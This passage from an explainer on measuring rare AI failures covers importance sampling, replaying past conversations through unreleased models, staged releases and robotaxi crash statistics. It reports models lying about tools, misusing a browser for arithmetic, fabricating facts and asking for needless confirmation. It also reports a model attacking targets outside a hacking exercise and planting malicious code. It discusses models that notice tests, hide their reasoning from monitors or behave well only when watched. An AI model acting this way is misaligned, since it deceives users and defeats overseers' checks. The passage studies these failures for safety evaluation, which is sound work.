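The method has several weaknesses. Altering the model more strongly produces more failures but makes the weights on the samples more uneven, so the estimate is less stable. The grader can mislabel replies. Evaluators need access to the model's own weights, so a firm that rents its model through a provider usually can't use this version of the method. The 10,000 direct samples are a poor check on very rare failures, since a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in them about once. Angell and colleagues left requests with no directly observed failures out of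 their comparison with direct sampling, yet they report some estimates below 1 in a billion, which 10,000 samples can't confirm.

They also found that the wording of a request matters a great deal. They had another AI model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. Carefully measuring the risk of one phrasing therefore gives little idea of the risk when a thousand customers each phrase the request differently.

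To estimate the risk from unseen queries, Angell and colleagues used the distribution of their measured probabilities without fitting a line. If a share *F* of test queries have probabilities below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − *F*ⁿ. This worked well when they used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%. But if no test query exceeds the threshold, *F* is 1 and the formula gives a risk of zero for any number of new queries. To forecast beyond the worst test query, evaluators still need a fitted line or something like it, and importance sampling can supply better probabilities for the fit.

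### Sampling without a second model

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from statistical physics to bias the sampling instead of altering the model. The method starts with one reply, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It always keeps the new reply if it is closer to the rare behaviour, but only some of the time if it is further away. After many rounds, this produces plenty of rare replies, and a reweighting step recovers their original probabilities. The method needs replies from the model but not its weights.

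They tested it on a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and asked how often it produced text that was very hard to read. Each method had a budget of roughly 400 million tokens, which gave direct sampling 4.2 million stories. Biased sampling measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. In slides presented in July 2026, Dorman and colleagues give the improvement as a factor of 10⁸, but the paper makes no claim that precise.

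Under strong bias, the process often got stuck on one extreme reply, such as a story that repeated the same syllable dozens of times, and the researchers had to discard runs that had not converged. Doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates for the rarest outcomes by nearly 100%, so those estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude. For one of four other opening texts, the biased method reached less far into one tail of the distribution than direct sampling did.

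A more serious problem for safety tests is that the method needs a measure that changes gradually. A wrong payment either happens or doesn't, so it can't show which runs came closer to failure. The refund firm would need a stand-in that tracks wrong payments closely, such as the number of identity checks the agent skipped. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the 400 million words and word parts covered only one opening text and one measure.

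Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also sample only from the original model. They regularly shift the sampling budget towards partial replies that look more likely to end in failure, based on the model's internal activity. This was more efficient than direct sampling on safety tasks.

Other researchers vary the input and keep the output fixed. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton, compares two methods of estimating how often random inputs lead a small model to a particular output. The first method searches for inputs that produce the output, and the second extrapolates from the model's internal activity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. In both papers, the event is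 that a particular word or word part is the model's most likely next one, which is much narrower than a wrong payment at the end of a conversation.

Deliberately provoking failures is also risky, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, because a severe failure can be dangerous even during a test. The refund firm can deal with this by running the altered agent on a copy of its payment system that moves no money.

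It can then score 1,000 requests, use importance sampling on the riskiest if it has the model's weights, and plot the ten highest scores to see whether they lie near a line. A forecast well above 200 wrong payments a month would be a good reason to delay the release. A forecast of 54 would be weaker evidence for going ahead, because if the requests left out a kind of fraud, the forecast would be lower and the plot would not show the omission. Drawing the 1,000 requests from real customer traffic, instead of having experts invent them, makes such an omission less likely.

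## Replaying past user conversations through an unreleased model

The refund firm has records of what real customers wrote to the old version. It can send those messages to the new version and see how the new version replies. OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT conversations and calls the method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

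### How the simulation works

1. Evaluators draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation just after the chosen message, which removes the current model's reply and everything that followed.
3. The new model writes the missing reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the evaluators add any important ones to their list.
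5. They freeze the grading procedure for each behaviour on the list, in this case a set of instructions for an AI grader.
6. They count how often each behaviour occurs and publish that rate as the forecast.
7. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

Step 7 checks the forecast but not the grader, because a grader that makes the same mistakes before and after release will give consistent results even though they are wrong.

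If the refund firm replays 200,000 requests, a version that pays the wrong person at exactly the firm's limit of 1 in 10,000 would do so about 20 times. The count could easily fall anywhere from 12 to 31 by chance, but the firm would have a usable estimate from a realistic mix of requests.

The method replaces only one reply, so the old version's earlier messages stay in the conversation. If the old version had already asked for proof of identity, the new version would start with that proof, and the replay would not show whether the new version would have asked for it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But a refund depends more on earlier steps than most chat replies do, so the firm should also replay from the first message and grade whether the agent asks for proof.

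### The GPT-5 study

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues forecast the behaviour of each of the last three models from conversations with its predecessor. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as misstating what a tool had returned.

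For GPT-5.4 they preregistered three hypotheses. The first was that the simulation would forecast rates better than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The second was that it would also forecast them better than Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic.

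The team first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### What the forecasts got right

For disallowed content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7. Across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

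Thirteen cases are a small sample, and the two methods differed on only five of them. Three of those five concerned extremism, where Challenging Prompts had recorded no failures for any model and so could not predict a change. If the 13 cases were independent, the paired interval recommended for small pass-or-fail tests would put the simulation's advantage between 3 and 64 percentage points. The other 14 disallowed-content rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and the simulation was right on 8 of them and Challenging Prompts on 9. The firm would not know before a release which rates will change a lot, so it would have to act on the forecasts for all of them.

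In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecast rates were often close to the real ones. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was 1.5-fold, such as a forecast of 15 or 6.7 when the true rate is 10.

However, some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate highly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error was about 1.5-fold for both.

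### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count, then averaged the scores over the categories. The simulation beat the "same rate as the last model" forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66), which does not support the first hypothesis. The April forecasts originally looked better (*p* = 0.20), partly because someone entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the same-rate forecast look worse than it was.

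| GPT-5.4 behaviour | Same rate as GPT-5.2 | Simulation | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Selected categories, per 100,000 replies.*

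The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, while a forecast based on the old rate would have missed it. But the simulation was wrong by a factor of 21 about calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. It forecast a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues write that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. Calculator hacking alone doesn't explain the poor average, because the total score would still slightly favour the old rates without it.

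The errors also tended to be underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates. Five of the 20 behaviours were more than twice as common as forecast, and none were less than half as common. If the refund firm's replay forecast one wrong payment in 20,000 requests, half the firm's limit, and its forecasts had similar errors, there would be perhaps a one in four chance that the real rate exceeded the limit.

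The simulation did better against Challenging Prompts, scoring higher in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The comparison also puts Challenging Prompts at a slight disadvantage. OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty, and the researchers converted the results into a rate by fitting a line for each category to just three earlier models.

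### Unrealistic tests and changing traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users send the new model different requests. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers separated these errors by replaying its real conversations with users through the same model. Any difference between this replay and the model's real behaviour must come from the simulated environment. The original forecast used the same model and simulated environment, so it can differ from the replay only because the conversations differ.

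Suppose the refund firm forecasts 4 wrong payments per 100,000 requests and later finds 12. It then replays the new version's own requests and gets 5. The environment accounts for a factor of 12/5, or 2.4, and the change in requests for a factor of 5/4, or 1.25, which multiply to give the threefold error. Both errors made this forecast too low, but in other cases they can partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. The refund firm can check for this problem before release by replaying old requests through the old version and comparing the results with what that version actually did.

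Changes in traffic are harder to correct for because nobody has seen the future requests. The GPT-5.4 result covers an ordinary upgrade of a chat product, and the researchers warn against assuming that forecasts would stay accurate after a large change in what a model can do. If the refund firm's new version could pay out instantly, it might attract fraudsters who had ignored the old one. Even with the same model, rates often varied more from week to week than between releases, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of that. The researchers now think the most recent conversations may be the best to replay.

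The sample can also leave out some users and conversations. The study excluded business customers, users who had not agreed to share their data and, for technical reasons, all conversations with attached files. A refund firm that excluded conversations with attachments would have no forged bank letters in its sample.

### Simulating tools

Replaying a chat reply takes little besides the conversation, but replaying an agent's work also takes systems for it to act on. If a refund agent looked up an old order in today's database, it would find that the firm had already paid the refund. If it had access to the live payment system, it could pay the wrong person during the test.

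Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed a judge model the real ending of each task and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these four resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A judge that could not tell the endings apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

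That is strong evidence for those tasks, but the sample included only tasks for which OpenAI could recover the full state of the code, and these may be easier to simulate than the rest. The researchers had also improved the simulator against this same judge over eight rounds, and another judge might detect different clues.

OpenAI has used the method on later models. Its GPT-5.5 system card includes estimates of disallowed content from replayed user traffic, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, which is 53% fewer than the 73 the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received on the same tasks. If the two counts are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, however. OpenAI treats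 these results as evidence about use by its own staff, since outside customers do different work.

### Whether the model notices the test

Replayed conversations come from real users, so they should contain fewer signs of a test than prompts that evaluators write. To check this, Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation came from a test. Other graders read the model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test and for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

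| Source | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-bench coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The simulated rates are close to the real ones and far below the rates in the ordinary tests. But in this experiment GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. An unreleased model would be continuing conversations that another model began, and it might detect the difference.

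The Astra results are less reassuring because its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so it is not a clean baseline. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge comparison, in which the judge mistook Astra's simulated endings for real ones 42.6% of the time. After removing every task on which either model showed awareness, OpenAI still counted about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra.

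That check removes only the awareness that a model writes down. The AI publication Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than measured. This affects the misbehaviour counts too, because the graders look for deception partly by reading the model's reasoning. If a model stops writing down its intentions, its measured rate of deception could fall without any change in what it does.

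Another criticism applies even if the replay is perfectly realistic. *Deployment Awareness*, an essay on the limits of evaluation, argues that a misaligned model could pass tests without recognising them, by behaving well unless it was confident that the situation was real. Making a test look more like ordinary use doesn't remove this problem, because ordinary use rarely gives a model that confidence either. A refund agent of this kind would act properly throughout 200,000 replays, and might pay a fraudster only after some sign that the money was moving, such as a confirmed bank transfer. No current evidence suggests that a refund agent would plan this way, but a clean replay can't rule it out.

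### Replay without private data

Outside evaluators seldom have access to a developer's user conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent OpenAI data. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

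In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), about 95% of the WildChat forecasts came within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but too imprecise for a firm that has set a fixed limit on the failure rate. Outsiders usually have to grade responses without seeing the model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on deceptive behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

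With WildChat, errors were about 37 times larger on the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, than on the others. This is unsurprising, since two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. An outside auditor of the refund agent would therefore learn little from WildChat and would need refund conversations.

Public data can still help compare developers, which is hard to do with private records. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for probing models with invented scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. This could be because ordinary conversations reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or because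 common faults, such as overconfident answers, drive both rankings. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and they acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models.

Anthropic has piloted another way of giving outsiders access, in which it ran questions from Stanford, Oxford and METR on samples of about 250,000 real conversations each. This shows how people use released models, so it can't replace replaying conversations through an unreleased one.

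### Rare and severe harms

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. This limit follows from the sample size, since the GPT-5.4 forecast drew on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. A behaviour at that limit would appear once on average in a sample that size, and not at all 37% of the time. By the rule of three, evaluators would need about 600,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would need more to estimate its rate even roughly, because ten occurrences still leave a standard error of about a third of the estimate.

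The third hypothesis, that GPT-5.4 would show no new misbehaviour in more than 0.003% of traffic, has a similar basis. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations after release and assumed that the audit would find any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average in that sample, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The audit found none, as they had predicted.

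The weak point is the assumption that the audit never overlooks a behaviour that occurs ten times, which is supported by only one case. When the researchers ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, they found calculator hacking, which OpenAI had not been tracking when it released that model. But calculator hacking was also the most common misaligned behaviour in the study, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would catch a behaviour that occurs ten times in 700,000.

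Some harms matter even at much lower rates. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. If the refund agent had such a failure, users would encounter it about once every five months, and evaluators would need 30 million replays, or 15 months of the firm's traffic, for a 95% chance of seeing it. Evaluators could replay risky conversations more often and weight the results to correct for this, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future work, but that helps only if the old conversations contain something that triggers the failure.

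The situations that matter most may never have occurred. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Vojta argues that the most dangerous opportunities for a powerful AI are too expensive to stage as a test. He concludes that testing on scenarios that could have been real, which is close to what replay does, is worth trying but probably won't solve the problem.

Targeted tests can reach situations that past traffic lacks. None of Astra's 54,218 replayed coding tasks produced a flag at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. AISI instead gave Astra very hard simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to the same OpenAI system card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled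 it out more explicitly. In some of these attacks it tried to slip malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so AISI could not tell how often it would attack real targets. The tests found a failure that the replay of ordinary work had given OpenAI no reason to expect, though the 12% rate doesn't predict how often it would occur in everyday use.

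## Releasing in stages and monitoring use

A replay can only use requests that customers have already sent, so the refund firm eventually has to let real customers use the new version. In a staged release, it starts with a small share of them and widens the release only if the results are acceptable. The firm's first stage is 20,000 requests, or 1% of a month's traffic. Later stages are 100,000 requests, then 500,000, then all traffic.

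Before the new version handles its first request, the firm should write down who will get it, what counts as a wrong payment, how long it will wait for reports, and how many wrong payments will stop the release. If it sets that limit after seeing the count, it will be tempted to explain failures away, for instance by blaming a customer who typed the wrong account number. It also needs a quick way to switch back to the old version.

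### What the firm has to count

The firm needs an accurate count of uses. If customers send an average of five messages per refund and the firm counts each message as a use, its measured failure rate will be one fifth of the true rate. The firm should also leave out requests that the agent passes to staff. If the agent passes on 40% of requests, a stage of 20,000 requests contains only 12,000 trials.

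A staged release also needs a way to notice failures, and this takes time. Suppose customers report 30% of wrong payments within a week. If the agent fails at exactly the firm's limit of 1 in 10,000, a stage of 20,000 requests will produce 2 wrong payments on average but only 0.6 reports in the first week, so there is a 55% chance that the firm will receive no reports that week. Waiting longer helps, but some victims never complain. The firm can estimate how many wrong payments it misses by using two separate ways of finding them. If it finds 12 through complaints and 10 through an audit of risky payments, and 6 of these appear in both, the total is probably about 12 × 10 / 6, or 20, of which the firm has found 16. This estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same obvious cases.

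Finally, the firm needs a fair comparison group, so it should assign customers to the two versions at random and run both over the same weeks. If it offers the new version only to volunteers or long-standing customers, differences between customers could be mistaken for differences between versions. If the firm can score outcomes accurately, 20,000 requests per version give a minimum detectable effect of about 1.2 percentage points for the completion rate, compared with about 20 points for 60 unpaired tasks. This stage can therefore show whether the new version is better at the job. For wrong payments, the comparison group mainly helps the firm tell whether a sudden rise comes from the new version or from a wave of fraud that affects both.

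### What 20,000 requests can show

| True rate of wrong payments | Expected number | Chance of none | Chance of four or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (half the limit) | 1 | 37% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 2 | 13.5% | 95% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% | 63% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 6 | 0.2% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 (ten times the limit) | 20 | 1 in 500 million | 0.002% |

*Assuming independent requests and that the firm notices every wrong payment.*

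A clean stage almost rules out a failure rate ten times the limit. But a version exactly at the limit has a clean stage 13.5% of the time, so a clean stage isn't enough for the firm to conclude that the new version meets its target.

Stopping the release at the first wrong payment would be too strict, because it would reject a version with half the allowed error rate 63% of the time. Stopping at the fifth would wrongly reject a version at the limit only about 5% of the time, but would usually let through a version at twice the limit. The second stage, with 100,000 requests, should catch that version. A version at the limit would make 10 wrong payments on average in this stage, and stopping at 16 would catch a version at twice the limit 84% of the time.

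The small first stage is still worthwhile because it reduces the damage. A version with an error rate ten times the limit would make about 20 wrong payments in the first stage, compared with 2,000 in a month of full release.

### Checking the results as they arrive

The firm will look at the data before a stage ends, and it should, but frequent checks raise the number of false alarms. Suppose the two versions complete refunds equally well, and the firm compares them at five evenly spaced points with an ordinary 5% test each time. At least one check will show a significant difference about 14% of the time. This is lower than the 23% for five separate experiments because each check reuses the earlier data. Testing at about 1.6% each time brings the overall rate back to 5%, but only if the firm keeps to the five planned checks.

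A sequential test lets the firm check after every request. For wrong payments, it can use a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two failure rates explain the data. Let *p*₀ be the limit, 1 in 10,000, and *p*₁ a rate the firm would want to catch, here 3 in 10,000. After *n* requests with *k* wrong payments, the ratio is

*E* = (*p*₁/*p*₀)^*k* × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))^(*n* − *k*).

The firm stops the release if *E* reaches 20. Each wrong payment multiplies *E* by 3, and each correctly handled request shrinks it by about 0.02%. Suppose wrong payments occur at requests 900, 2,600, 4,100 and 5,800. *E* is about 12 after the third and about 25 after the fourth, so the firm then switches back to the old version.

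| Wrong payments so far | The firm stops if they occur within the first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 requests |
| 4 | 7,000 requests |
| 5 | 12,500 requests |
| 6 | 18,000 requests |
| 7 | 23,500 requests |

The firm can check the results whenever it likes, and stop at any time, while keeping the false alarm rate at or below 5%. This works because *E* starts at 1, never goes below zero, and does not tend to rise if the true rate is at or below the limit. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a quantity has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

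This test is less sensitive than a single check at the end. By request 20,000, it requires seven wrong payments to stop a version, compared with five for the single check. On average, it stops a version at ten times the limit after about 4,000 requests, but takes well over 150,000 to stop one at twice the limit. A version at one and a half times the limit will probably never trigger it. The firm can catch smaller excesses by averaging several ratios with different values of *p*₁, which keeps the same guarantee.

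The firm can use the same formula to decide when to widen the release. With *p*₁ set to 1 in 50,000, below the limit, *E* reaches 20 after about 37,500 requests if there are no wrong payments, or about 57,600 if there is one. A test of fixed length needs fewer requests (30,000 and 47,400), but with this method the firm can extend the test after a failure without raising its chance of approving a version that breaks the limit.

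### Robotaxis as a test case

Waymo's driverless taxis have the most developed public record of a staged release. They opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In Phoenix they drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers, using the 271.3 million driverless miles its taxis had driven up to June 2026.

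| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

*Counts and intervals calculated from Waymo's percentages, treating the human rate as exactly known.*

The intervals are narrow enough to rule out chance as the explanation, but those for single cities need more care. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. At the human rate, its miles in Los Angeles would have produced about 10 serious crashes, so having none is strong evidence that Waymo's crash rate is lower. Its miles in Atlanta would have produced only 1.9, and average drivers would have had none 15% of the time. The Atlanta result is therefore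 about as informative as a clean first stage for the refund agent.

Most of the dispute is about the human benchmark. Waymo divides police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates by the miles people drive there, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32% that people don't report to the police, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which probably understates its reductions in those categories.

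The unit matters more, because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. In 2022, the national rate was 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that counts each of its own cars in a crash has to compare its rate with the second number, since the first would make its record look about 1.7 times as bad.

### Criticisms and replies

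Waymo does its own analysis, which is a reason for caution. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, checked it for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They began with 1,692 federal crash records from all operators of driverless cars between 2021 and 2024, and had 736 left after removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and events that weren't really crashes. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They counted 159 such crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

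Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate, with an interval of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81% (68% to 89%). The judgement about what people would report is subjective, but it differs from Waymo's assumption, and the results still agree well. The study relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, as any outside study must. It would take a very large error in those figures to explain the gap, since overstating the miles by 10% would lower the crash rate by only about 9%.

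In Zipper (2026), *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, several researchers raise further objections, including that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. Teoh and colleagues confirm that this matters. In the 64 crashes they studied, about half of the Waymo cars were empty, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car had occupants. But airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* reports that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large. Empty cars therefore can't account for most of the difference.

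Another objection is that Waymo mostly drives on slow city streets. Its benchmark already excludes freeways, which answers much of this objection but not all of it. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody can correct for this difference because there is no data on human mileage by speed limit. Time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Do Time of Day and Day of Week Matter* that human drivers crash more often at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If Waymo drives more at night than people do, the standard benchmark understates how often humans would crash driving at the same times.

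Waymo has not driven enough miles for its fatal crashes to show whether it is safer than human drivers, based on RAND's estimate of the miles required. Zipper cites a researcher who divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven at the time by its two fatal crashes and found a worse record than the human average of one death per 80 million miles. The Argument replies that this compares crashes per vehicle with deaths across all vehicles. Counted per vehicle, human drivers have one fatal crash per 56 million miles. Waymo would have had about 2.3 fatal crashes at that rate, and it had two.

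People also disagree about which human drivers self-driving cars should be compared with. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo has also compared its cars in simulation with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman prefers comparing them with a "careful and competent" driver, who would slow down in a chaotic school drop-off before any emergency arose.

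Researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans proposed comparing robotaxis in New York with professional drivers. In July 2026 they reported that Waymo had 1.5 times the serious crash rate of the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars, based on 3 Waymo crashes and 16 others. According to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, the researchers have retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. Even with perfect data, such small counts would give an interval of about 0.3 to 5 times the professional rate. In *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, Open Plans now calls Waymo's record encouraging but still wants companies to compare themselves with professional drivers. That request is reasonable because robotaxis in New York would mostly replace professionals.

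### What data from use leave out

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that companies and regulators collect most data on deployed systems to spot problems, but people then use the data to compare systems. California, for example, required developers to report how often their self-driving systems disengaged during road tests. A developer that tested on difficult streets would look worse than one that stayed in quiet suburbs. The refund firm could make the same mistake if it compared agents by complaints, because a friendlier agent might draw fewer complaints while still paying just as many of the wrong people.

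Lin and colleagues recommend starting with the claim and asking which data would support it. They advise doing this before release, because a firm may never recover information it didn't log. For the refund firm, the claim might be that, among all current customers, the new version pays the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the requests it handles, counting errors reported within 60 days.

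Unreported failures are the most obvious gap in monitoring. Human drivers don't report around half of their crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and other robotaxi companies don't have to publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing only the mix of crash types. This comparison covers every company but doesn't measure how often their vehicles crash.

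The problem is not limited to cars. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST report published in March, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. Participants said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic failures over common ones. One complained that people ignore uncertainty when they monitor systems. According to the report, a model's developer, the company that hosts it and the business that uses it each have only part of the information. The refund firm, for example, can see its payments but not changes inside the model it rents, and the model's provider cannot see the payments.

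Users' behavior also changes as a release grows. While the new version handles 1% of requests, a fraudster who finds a trick that works on it will usually reach the old version on the next attempt from another account. After full release, the fraudster can repeat the trick from any account, and others may learn it. The failure rate can therefore rise after a clean early stage, even if the agent stays the same. The firm should keep counting failures, and keep the ability to switch back, for some time after full release.

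Koopman told Zipper that robotaxi companies should "reset the odometer" after major software changes. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its versions because dividing them reduces statistical power, and it adds that recent miles make up most of the total. Waymo drives enough to restart its count of miles for serious crashes. At the human rate, a serious crash occurs about once in 5 million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show that a new version does better. Waymo would cover that distance in under a month at its current pace. For fatal crashes, it would need about 170 million miles without one, which would take around ten months, and few software versions last that long.

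At full volume, restarting takes the refund firm only about half a day of traffic. It still has to wait weeks for customers to report wrong payments, and by then it may have updated the agent again. Formal methods can give partial weight to the earlier version's record. The firm also has to know that something changed. Participants in the NIST workshops named rapid releases by vendors as a barrier to monitoring, and a provider might alter a rented model without telling the firm. Running the 60 tasks every night would reveal a large change but not a small one.

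Once every customer uses the new version, the firm has no comparison group. If wrong payments then double, it can't tell whether the agent has got worse or fraud has increased. METR's second developer trial had a related problem when programmers refused to work without AI. The firm can keep a comparison group by leaving a random 5% of customers on the old version for a few months. Those customers make 100,000 requests a month, enough to show small differences in completion rates, but the comparison is much weaker for wrong payments. If the old version normally makes 5 a month in that group and fraud doubles, it will make about 10, and chance could easily hide that increase in a single month. If the new version is better, those customers also get worse service in the meantime.

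## Combining earlier evidence with failure-free operation

The classical test requires the same number of clean requests (requests handled without a wrong payment) from every system, about 30,000, however carefully the system was built. By the time the refund firm releases its new version, it has forecasts, replays and test results that the classical test does not use. Bayesian analysis can include this earlier evidence in the prior, but a test with no failures does little to correct a bad prior.

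### Why a full prior is fragile

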